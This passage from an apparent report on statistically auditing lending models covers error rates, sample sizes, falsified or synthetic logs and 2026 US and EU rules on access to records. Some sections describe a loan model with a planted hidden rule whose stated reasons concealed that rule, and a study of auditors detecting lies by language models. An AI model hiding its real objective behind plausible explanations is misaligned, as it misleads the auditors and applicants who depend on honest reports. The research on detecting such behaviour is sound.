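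Before learning the answer, teams would give a probability for each possible objective, including innocent explanations. The researchers would give one score for noticing a departure from the declared objective and another for naming the right cause. A team that had only the basic log and confidently accused one of the three lenders with a 0.9 cut-off in Eastside should lose points even if it happened to be right.

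The study would also need many innocent lenders. An auditor who wrongly accuses 10% of them would have a 73% chance of accusing none out of three, but only a 4% chance of accusing none out of 30.

Some logs could include a stated reason for each decision, like the "decision receipt" that *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) proposes for AI agents' choices. These reasons might not help, because those given by Ashuach and colleagues' loan model nearly always sounded right and never mentioned the rule it was following. Giving auditors logs from lenders with planted objectives and false stated reasons would show whether the auditors believed those reasons.

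## False accusations and the amount of data needed

The proportion of innocent operators largely determines how far a regulator can trust its test results. Researchers who plant hidden objectives in lenders know this proportion, but a regulator screening a real market doesn't. Suppose 50 of 1,000 operators have an undisclosed objective, and the regulator's test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The regulator flags 40 of the 50 guilty operators and about 48 of the 950 innocent ones, so fewer than half of its accusations are right.

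The share of accusations that are wrong is

α × I / (α × I + power × G),

where α is the false-positive rate, I is the share of operators that are innocent and G is the share that are guilty. With the same test, the results depend heavily on G:

| Guilty operators per 1,000 | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

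Kline and Walters use this relationship to show that when nearly every employer is innocent, most accusations based on an ordinary significance test are false, however powerful the test is. In the middle row, almost half of the accusations would be false even if the test caught all 50 guilty operators.

A stricter threshold reduces false accusations, but the regulator then misses more guilty operators. If it keeps the same records and lowers the false-positive rate to 1%, its power falls to 59%. It catches about 29 guilty operators and accuses about 10 innocent ones, so three-quarters of its accusations are right. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 16 guilty operators and accuses one innocent one.

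The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kline and Walters show that a regulator minimises its expected losses by investigating when the probability of guilt exceeds κ/(κ + γ), where κ is the loss from investigating an innocent employer and γ is the loss from missing a guilty one. The 80% threshold in their résumé calculations therefore treats a false accusation as four times as bad as a missed discriminator, which helps explain why they catch no more than a tenth of the discriminators.

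The regulator could also retest the flagged operators using new records. A second test with the same error rates would flag 32 of the 40 guilty operators and two or three of the 48 innocent ones, so about 93% of the remaining accusations would be right. If a gap in a log prompted the investigation, finding it again in the same log adds no evidence, so the records have to be new.

### Testing many groups, products and definitions

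An auditor who compares five groups on four loan products, with three definitions of a bad decision, runs 60 tests on one lender. If the lender treats everyone alike, testing at the 5% level produces three false findings on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 95%, and a regulator that accused every operator with any significant result would accuse about 906 of the 950 innocent ones. Real tests overlap, so the regulator would probably accuse fewer operators, but innocent operators would still average three false findings each.

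*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates audits of 26 groups at once, with only 1,000 people in total. If no group is worse off, an auditor who tested each group at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests would wrongly flag at least one in about 74% of audits.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. With 60 tests, each p-value must fall below about 0.08%, and the power of a test that had 80% power at the 5% threshold drops to about 30%.

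A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to groups within one model. The procedure uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

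1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the one in position k with k × α/m, where α is now the false discovery rate the auditor will accept.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is within its limit, and flag that group and every group before it.

Suppose an auditor tests ten groups with α at 5%, and four of them have p-values above 0.2. The other six are these:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Flag? |
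|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No |

Uncorrected tests would flag all six, and dividing the 5% by ten would flag only the first two. In the market of 1,000 operators, controlling the false discovery rate at 10% would flag about 22, about 20 of them guilty. The regulator would make far fewer false accusations than before, but it would miss 30 guilty operators instead of ten.

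Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that this weaker kind of control is suitable for flagging groups because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of good performance. That is reasonable when a flag only leads to a closer look, but less so when a regulator publishes the list, because a tenth of the named operators may be innocent and readers can't tell which ones.

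Even a large experiment may single out few firms. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) reanalyses the résumé experiment on 108 large US companies to decide which a regulator should audit. Its method confidently selects 17 firms, while an earlier method selects six.

These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test, including those that found nothing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) warns that auditors can choose whichever fairness measure suits their goals, and asks them to report every measure they tried. An operator's own consultant could exploit this freedom as easily as a hostile investigator, by publishing only the comparisons that supported their side.

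### How many records a comparison needs

To compare denial rates p₁ and p₂ at 5% significance with 80% power, an auditor needs about this many records in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 10% and 18%, this is 7.84 × 0.2376/0.0064, or about 290. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps need far more records:

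| Denial rates | Records needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
| 10% and 18% | 290 |
| 10% and 14% | 1,030 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,830 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,730 |

A regression usually needs a larger sample, because its controls are correlated with group membership. If half the applicants live in Eastside, and 80% of them are Black compared with 20% of the other half, address accounts for 36% of the variation in race. Controlling for address then increases the sample needed to estimate the effect of race by a factor of about 1/(1 − 0.36), from 3,830 to 5,990.

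Small lenders may never produce that many records. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a year, 100 of them from one minority group, and denies 12% of that group and 10% of everyone else. An auditor with one year of records has about a 9% chance of detecting this two-point gap. The observed gap would have to be at least 6.7 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the size of the true gap more than threefold. About one in 17 significant results would wrongly show the minority group being denied less often than everyone else. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would require nearly 23 years of records, and few lenders keep one model that long.

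Small groups cause the same problem at large operators. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risk, divides patients into 78 groups. The median group has 308 patients, 54 groups have fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, has 30. By the formula, an auditor comparing two lending groups of 308 could reliably detect a gap of about eight points, such as 10% against 18%. With 30 in each group, the gap would have to be about 29 points, such as 10% against 39%. Even with unlimited records on everyone else, detecting 10% against 12% takes about 2,070 records from the smaller group.

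Some groups are too small for an auditor to detect unequal treatment. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model refuses 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before an auditor has significant evidence that the group is worse off. They also examine a rule that ignores group size and flags any gap above ten points. On the COMPAS data, this rule flagged one small group in roughly half of 20 random splits and cleared it in the rest. On census data, it missed a statistically significant gap in a large group because the gap was below the threshold.

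Their alternative uses the standard large-sample test only if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses Bayesian methods to calculate a range of plausible gaps, starting from an assumption that favours no particular rates. The range shows the uncertainty in small groups but can't remove it.

*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) recommends pooling data from several sites because test sets in its field, higher education, rarely exceed 2,000 cases. An auditor could similarly combine the records of many small lenders that use one vendor's model. The pooled records would provide evidence about the vendor's model but might reveal little about any one lender, which could have set its own cut-off or overridden the model's decisions.

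### Large samples and spurious gaps

The sample-size formula deals only with chance, and more records don't remove omitted-variable bias or infra-marginality. For the lender that ignores race but checks unrecorded cash reserves, and so denies 16% of Black applicants and 14% of similar white ones, the chance of a false accusation rises with the size of the log:

| Records per group | Chance of a significant gap |
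|---|---|
| 500 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | Nearly 100% |

The 5% false-positive rate therefore applies only to innocent operators whose records show no gap except by chance. Suppose 95 of the 950 innocent operators have a legitimate but unrecorded reason for a gap. With unlimited records and a very strict threshold, the regulator would flag all 50 guilty operators and all 95 of these innocent ones. Only about a third of its accusations would be right, and more data of the same kind would not improve that.

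One response is to test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance rather than zero, as Cherian and Candès do. An auditor who thinks unrecorded factors could account for three percentage points would flag only lenders whose gap is significantly larger than that. The auditor might base the tolerance on results like those of the race-blind underwriting software, which still showed a gap of 1.5 points for Black applicants. With a tolerance, a lender with a small hidden penalty passes, and the test needs more data. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15% takes about 680 records per group when testing against zero and about 4,260 with a tolerance of three points.

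### Simulated audits with incomplete records

Zaccour and colleagues measured how much worse an audit becomes when its data deteriorate. They used two public datasets, one on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and one on 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They trained a model on 70% of each dataset to predict reoffending or public health insurance coverage, audited it for racial gaps on the other 30%, and repeated this over 100 random splits. They also created versions with very large gaps by relabelling people's race.

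Their auditors had group totals, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records from which they had to rebuild the model. The next table covers the middle level. It shows how often an audit with worse data gave an estimate inside the 95% range from the full audit data, averaged over both datasets and several measures of the gap:

| Change to the audit data | Estimates inside the full-data range |
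|---|---|
| Keep 80% of records | 90% |
| Keep 30% of records | 68% |
| Keep 3% of records | 22% |
| Remove the least important of 18 variables | 60% |
| Remove the six least important | 26% |
| Delete 1% of the disadvantaged group's values in five key variables | 72% |
| Delete 20% of those values | 6% |
| Replace the records with synthetic ones | 4% to 9% |

This standard is demanding because the full-data range is very narrow in an audit as large as New York's, which had 66,525 records, so an estimate can fall just outside the range and still support the same conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues say that auditors with complete data and a reasonable sample are very unlikely to reach the wrong conclusion. They consider samples below 1,000 unreliable and say that even good data should include at least several hundred records per group.

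In the parole data, where the true gap was seven points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 and 25% of samples of 500 pointed to a bias against the wrong group. Sampling from one fixed model should produce this error only about 1% and 5% of the time, respectively. The simulations probably gave higher figures because they also retrained the model and resampled the data.

The errors from removed variables and deleted values matter less to a records-only auditor than they appear to in the table. In the table, those errors arose because the auditor had to run incomplete records through the model to get its outputs. If the log already contains the decisions, deleting the income column doesn't change the approval rates, though it does damage any regression that uses income as a control.

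Auditors who rebuilt the model were about as accurate as those who had its outputs when both groups had the same number of records for measuring the gap. But the auditors who rebuilt the model had to use 70% of their records to do so. When they lacked even the least important variable, only 25% of their estimates fell inside the range.

Differential privacy, an anonymisation method, adds random noise to published figures so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. With strong noise, 84% of the estimates from group totals fell inside the range when the totals covered the full audit data, but only 12% did when they covered 1,000 people. With the milder noise that organisations are more likely to use, errors large enough to change the conclusion were rare even with 1,000 people.

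Synthetic data did much worse. A program makes it by learning the statistical patterns in the real records and generating artificial records from them, so an operator can share the file without exposing its customers. Wherever the real records contained a racial gap, the synthetic ones understated it. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, appeared to show equal treatment whether the true gap was small or very large. An auditor who accepted such a file could clear almost any operator, and collecting more synthetic records wouldn't help.

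### When the operator supplies the records

Zaccour and colleagues simulated only honest operators. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) also consider dishonest ones in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: access to the audited model's internals, the number of cases the auditor saw, and the size of the auditor's network, which they call compute.

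In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and the auditor saw between 4 and 100 of a classifier's decisions. More cases reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, and a larger auditing network reduced it by 2 to 10. Seeing the classifier's confidence and internal activity reduced it by only 1 to 3. This is encouraging for auditors who have only records, since a gap between groups is a property of the decisions themselves. The cases also came from a random pool, much like a log, rather than being picked one by one by the auditor. However, the auditing networks had trained on more than 1,000 classifiers whose true gaps were known, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

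The second task used 1,500 small classifiers whose developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different case. The auditor had to say which answers were genuine. The score is the AUROC, so guessing gives 0.50.

With decisions alone, the score stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of cases or the size of the network. Seeing the model's confidence added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer added another 0.06, and the first internal layer added 0.05. Beyond about 100 cases per model, more data hardly helped.

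In a third task, the auditor looked for lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer raised its score by 0.13 on average, and further layers added almost nothing. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal access, the score was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 achieved with 100 transcripts and one layer. An auditor trained on one kind of lie may do badly on others. With full access and the most data, the score averaged 0.99 on the kind used in training but 0.67 on new kinds.

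The result for altered answers is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an operator's own log. A plausible refusal looks the same whether the model produced it or someone substituted it later, and collecting more such records does not make them more trustworthy. The test was harder than some real audits, though, because the auditor judged each answer separately, on models it had never seen. Someone with a long log from one lender could look for similar applicants who received different decisions, although an employee's override would look the same as an alteration.

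Comparing the log with a source that the operator doesn't control is more promising. Suppose an outside count shows 1,000 applications from Eastside, but the lender hands over only 950. It denied 95 of those, so the denial rate appears to be 10%. If all the missing applications were denials, the true rate is 14.5%, and if all were approvals, it is 9.5%. An auditor can report this range without guessing why the records are missing. If any rate in the range would change the conclusion, the auditor should ask for the other 50 records before clearing the lender.

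Applicants can also help check individual entries. If 5% of entries are false and an auditor compares 60 of them, chosen at random, with the applicants' own decision letters, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is about 95%. If 1% are false, the auditor needs about 300 letters for the same chance. The auditor should draw the names from an outside list where possible, because a sample from the log can't reveal deleted cases. People who don't reply may also differ from those who do. Letters can confirm the decisions but usually not the inputs, so they wouldn't reveal a penalty the lender built into its repayment estimates.

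### Minimum data by method

The first four sample sizes below come from the formula for comparing two rates. They assume one planned comparison and complete, unfalsified records, and include no allowance for controls or a tolerance. The other methods have no equally simple formula, so the table gives the sample size from an example instead.

| Method | Fields | Outcomes | Eligible population | Sample size | Who must supply the data |
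|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on decisions | Decision, group and every legitimate factor | None | All applicants, including those refused | 3,830 per group for denial rates of 10% and 12% | Operator, or a regulator that collects its records |
| Outcome test | Group and approval | Repayment, or preferably profit | Approved borrowers, plus approval rates | 430 borrowers per group for repayment rates of 90% and 95% | Operator or loan servicer |
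| Redlining comparison | Location of each application or offer | None | Peers' applications, or everyone the model could have contacted | 280 applications each for the lender and its peers, for shares of 4% and 10% | Regulator for peers, operator for its contact lists |
| Paired test | The randomised trait and the response | None | Invented applicants | 1,180 applications per group for callback rates of 6.3% and 9.4% | Auditor |
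| Test between named objectives | Every input to each formula | Depends on the objectives | Cases where the objectives disagree | 20 cases, if the inputs are exact and one objective predicts every decision | Operator, plus outside data on the suspected motive |
| Implied weights | Ranking and personal characteristics | Estimated benefit to each person | Everyone the programme ranked | 7,767 households for PROGRESA | Operator for the ranking, researchers for a trial |
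| Pricing test for collusion | Price, its probability and the seller's cost | Sales | All pricing rounds | About nine billion rounds for a formal guarantee with five prices | Seller, with an independent check on costs |
| Comparing scores with outcomes | Score, group and recorded inputs | What the score claims to predict, and likely alternatives | Everyone scored, including those not selected | 49,618 patients in the health-care study | Operator, plus an independent source of outcomes |

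## Which records outsiders can get and what they can prove in law

Operators hold most of the records that these methods need, and few hand them over voluntarily. Outsiders can get some of them through the law, but lawmakers designed most of the routes for other purposes, so each leaves out something an auditor would want. These were the main ones in December 2026:

| Route | What it yields | Who can use it | Main gap |
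|---|---|---|---|
| HMDA reports (US) | Mortgage applications, with the decision and the applicant's race | Anyone | Credit scores |
| Small-business lending reports (US) | Nothing until lenders start collecting data in 2028 | Not settled | Prices and reasons for denial |
| Insurance rate filings (US) | The insurer's pricing method | Usually anyone, depending on the state | Prices for individual customers |
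| Court discovery (US) | Any records relevant to the claim | The parties to a lawsuit | Requires a credible claim first |
| Personal data requests (EU and UK) | One person's own data | That person | Everyone else's data |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Internal data from the largest online platforms | Approved researchers | Lenders, insurers and employers |
| AI Act logs (EU) | Logs from high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | Operators and regulators | No public access |

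### Records in the United States

HMDA data are the most useful of these records to an outsider. But one commenter on the CFPB's 2026 rule pointed out that HMDA reporting gives a lender that wants to discriminate a reason to discourage applications, because it then has no denials to report.

In 2010, Congress ordered similar reports for small-business loans, but lenders still don't have to produce them. Under the latest timetable, set out in KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), lenders that make at least 1,000 small-business loans in both 2026 and 2027 must start collecting data on 1 January 2028, with a grace period for the rest of that year. The 2023 version of the rule set the threshold at 100 loans. The CFPB also dropped prices and reasons for denial from the required fields, so an auditor will be able to compare approval rates but not check whether a lender charged some owners more. The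 new rule doesn't address what data the CFPB will publish.

Rate filings seldom include prices for individual customers, as Allstate's filing in Maryland did. Discovery in a US lawsuit can reach much further, because each side can demand the other's relevant records, which may include internal emails, training data and the model itself. But the plaintiff must first file a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is hard without records. HMDA data can supply those facts about mortgage lenders, but there is no equivalent for car lenders. Courts also often keep documents obtained in discovery confidential, so other auditors can't use them.

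US lenders must also tell people why they refused them credit. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB did not change this requirement or the rule that lenders keep their records for a set period. Rejected applicants could pool their letters, but the stated reasons may be false, as they were for the loan model with the planted rule.

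### Records in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has a month to reply. The Uber drivers used this right. It is most useful to an auditor when each person has many records, as a driver does. A borrower may have only one, so an auditor would need thousands of volunteers to study a lender this way.

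People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in important decisions that a company has fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to an Austrian customer who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court said that a complicated formula would not be enough, but that the company might comply by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation would be like a paired test result for an auditor, except that the operator runs the test and reports the answer.

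Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from very large platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to fundamental rights. A university team could request data on who saw which job advertisements, but not a bank's lending records.

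The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Regulators will be able to request the logs, but applicants and journalists will not. People affected by some decisions will have a right to an explanation.

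These logs may be of limited use even to a regulator. The Act requires them to help identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't require specific fields, such as each applicant's score. Six months is also a short period for statistical work, since a lender with 1,000 applications a year would have only about 500 records, and detecting a two-point gap for a small group could take decades of data.

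### What a gap in the records proves

Suppose an auditor finds that the example lender's approval rate is six points lower in Eastside, where most residents are Black. Where US law recognises disparate impact, a case usually has three stages:

1. The challenger shows that a particular policy causes the gap. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a statistical gap isn't enough if the challenger can't identify such a policy.
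2. The lender must then show that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. If it does, the challenger can still win by showing that a less harmful policy would meet the need as well.

The second stage is especially useful to an auditor who has only the records, because the lender has to produce evidence to defend itself. The log can't show why the cut-off is higher in Eastside, but the lender has its loss figures and repayment estimates.

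In a disparate-treatment case, the challenger must prove that race was a reason for the policy. The lender only has to offer a lawful explanation, which the challenger must then show is a pretext. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court required proof that the decision-maker acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Showing that the lender knew the policy would harm Black applicants is therefore not enough.

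The same cut-off of 0.9 in Eastside could therefore lead to different results:

| Reason for the cut-off | Disparate impact | Disparate treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty meant to keep out Black customers | Unlawful | Unlawful, if the challenger can prove the reason |
| Penalty meant to reduce lending in the east of the city | Unlawful unless the lender shows a business need | Lawful |
| Losses of 9 on Eastside defaults | Probably lawful | Lawful |
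| Underestimated repayment | Probably unlawful, because better estimates would serve the lender as well | Lawful |

Proving disparate treatment comes closer to proving an objective than showing disparate impact does, but it still doesn't establish what the objective is. A model that uses race to predict repayment treats people differently because of race, even if its only objective is profit. But a lender that secretly profits from late fees breaks neither rule if the fees are unrelated to a protected characteristic. Its customers would have a better case if they could show that it had deceived them.

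Statistics can help prove intent, but courts usually want other evidence too. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed other kinds of evidence, including the events leading up to a decision, departures from normal procedure and statements by the people involved. It said a pattern could be so stark that only race explained it, but that such cases were rare. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that neither statistical imbalances nor falling behind peer lenders could alone prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined and left the question to the courts.

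### How US agencies changed course in 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department then repealed its own disparate-impact rules without taking public comment, according to *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a paper from the civil-rights coalition The Leadership Conference. The CFPB's rule removing disparate-impact liability from credit regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

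The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. The Act has no counterpart to the Fair Housing Act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, wording the Supreme Court has read as covering discriminatory effects. The CFPB also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race to even out their results, which may be unconstitutional. It says this fear also discourages new products, including AI models that could expand access to credit.

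NCLC, the consumer-law group, replies that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact. Regulators had accepted disparate-impact claims in lending for about 50 years, and Congress amended the Act several times in that period without ruling them out. Other critics note that the Act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that there are degrees of intent.

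Both sides have a reasonable argument about the text, and the courts may not side with the CFPB. The agency counts two appeals courts that accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, though with little analysis of its wording, and two more that assumed such claims were possible. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that borrowers can still bring these claims and that judges need not defer to the agency.

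The dispute over evidence matters more for auditing models. Critics told the CFPB that disparate-impact liability is most needed where intent is hard to prove, as with AI credit models. The CFPB replied that deliberate proxies and pretexts remain unlawful, but that doesn't help if the model learned during training to avoid Eastside and nobody intended it.

The CFPB also narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants, which now covers only words and images directed at applicants or potential applicants. The lender must know, or have reason to know, that these would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Choosing where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement, even if few applications come from Black neighbourhoods as a result. The CFPB considers these ordinary business decisions and says the old rule could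 restrict free speech. NCLC expects more digital redlining, because lenders can select who sees their offers. Evidence like Fairway's branch locations and mailings could still support a claim of intentional discrimination, but not a discouragement claim under this rule.

Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) reports that the FTC followed on 7 August. The agency will no longer bring disparate-impact cases under any law, but it will still bring disparate-treatment cases under the credit Act. It also agreed to relax some obligations in earlier settlements that had relied on statistical evidence of disparate impact, including two with car-dealer groups.

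In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC argues that racial gaps can have many innocent causes and that an accusation of racism does serious harm, so the government should have clear evidence of motive before making one. This is a fair concern, but the second stage of a disparate-impact case lets the lender show an innocent cause. The FTC replies that this defence often provides little protection in practice.

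It also criticises estimating race from surnames and addresses. The method can mislead, but auditors of car loans often have nothing better. The FTC also calls Fisher's exact test "suspect". That test calculates how likely a gap between two groups would be by chance, and accepting the objection to it would rule out much of the ordinary statistical evidence in any discrimination case.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., before the rule took effect, arguing among other things that the CFPB had allowed too little time for comments and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued in October. Rouzer reports that they also object to new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

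### What remains under housing and state law

Disparate-impact claims about mortgages and home-equity loans are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted them in 2015. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) can't reverse that decision, but in January it proposed to repeal its rules on how these claims work and leave the standard to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The Act doesn't cover credit cards or ordinary car loans.

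An auditor has to look to state law for disparate-impact claims about credit. Greenberg Traurig names New York and Illinois as states where courts and agencies have allowed them. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that the state allows such claims on the same day the CFPB published its rule. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature has passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

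Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance on lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare on 17 September 2026. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* argues that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. It also describes disparate impact as a way to expose well-disguised intentional discrimination, which is close to a records-only auditor's aim. The guidance creates no new rights, but it shows where an auditor might take evidence that federal agencies no longer want. The same six-point gap could now start a case over a car loan in New York but might not in a state without a disparate-impact law.

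### Evaluators inside AI companies

A few outsiders now have much better access than any of these laws provide. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to work inside the company on specified subjects. The organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

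The developers chose these evaluators, whose access to a developer doesn't extend to the companies that use its models. A bank could build a loan system on one of these models with its own instructions, data and cut-offs, and an evaluator at the developer might never see any of those. Government examiners can inspect a bank's systems, but they generally keep their findings confidential. Rejected applicants, journalists, civil-rights groups and most academics have only the records they can collect. State investigators are often in the same position until they can get more through a subpoena or lawsuit.
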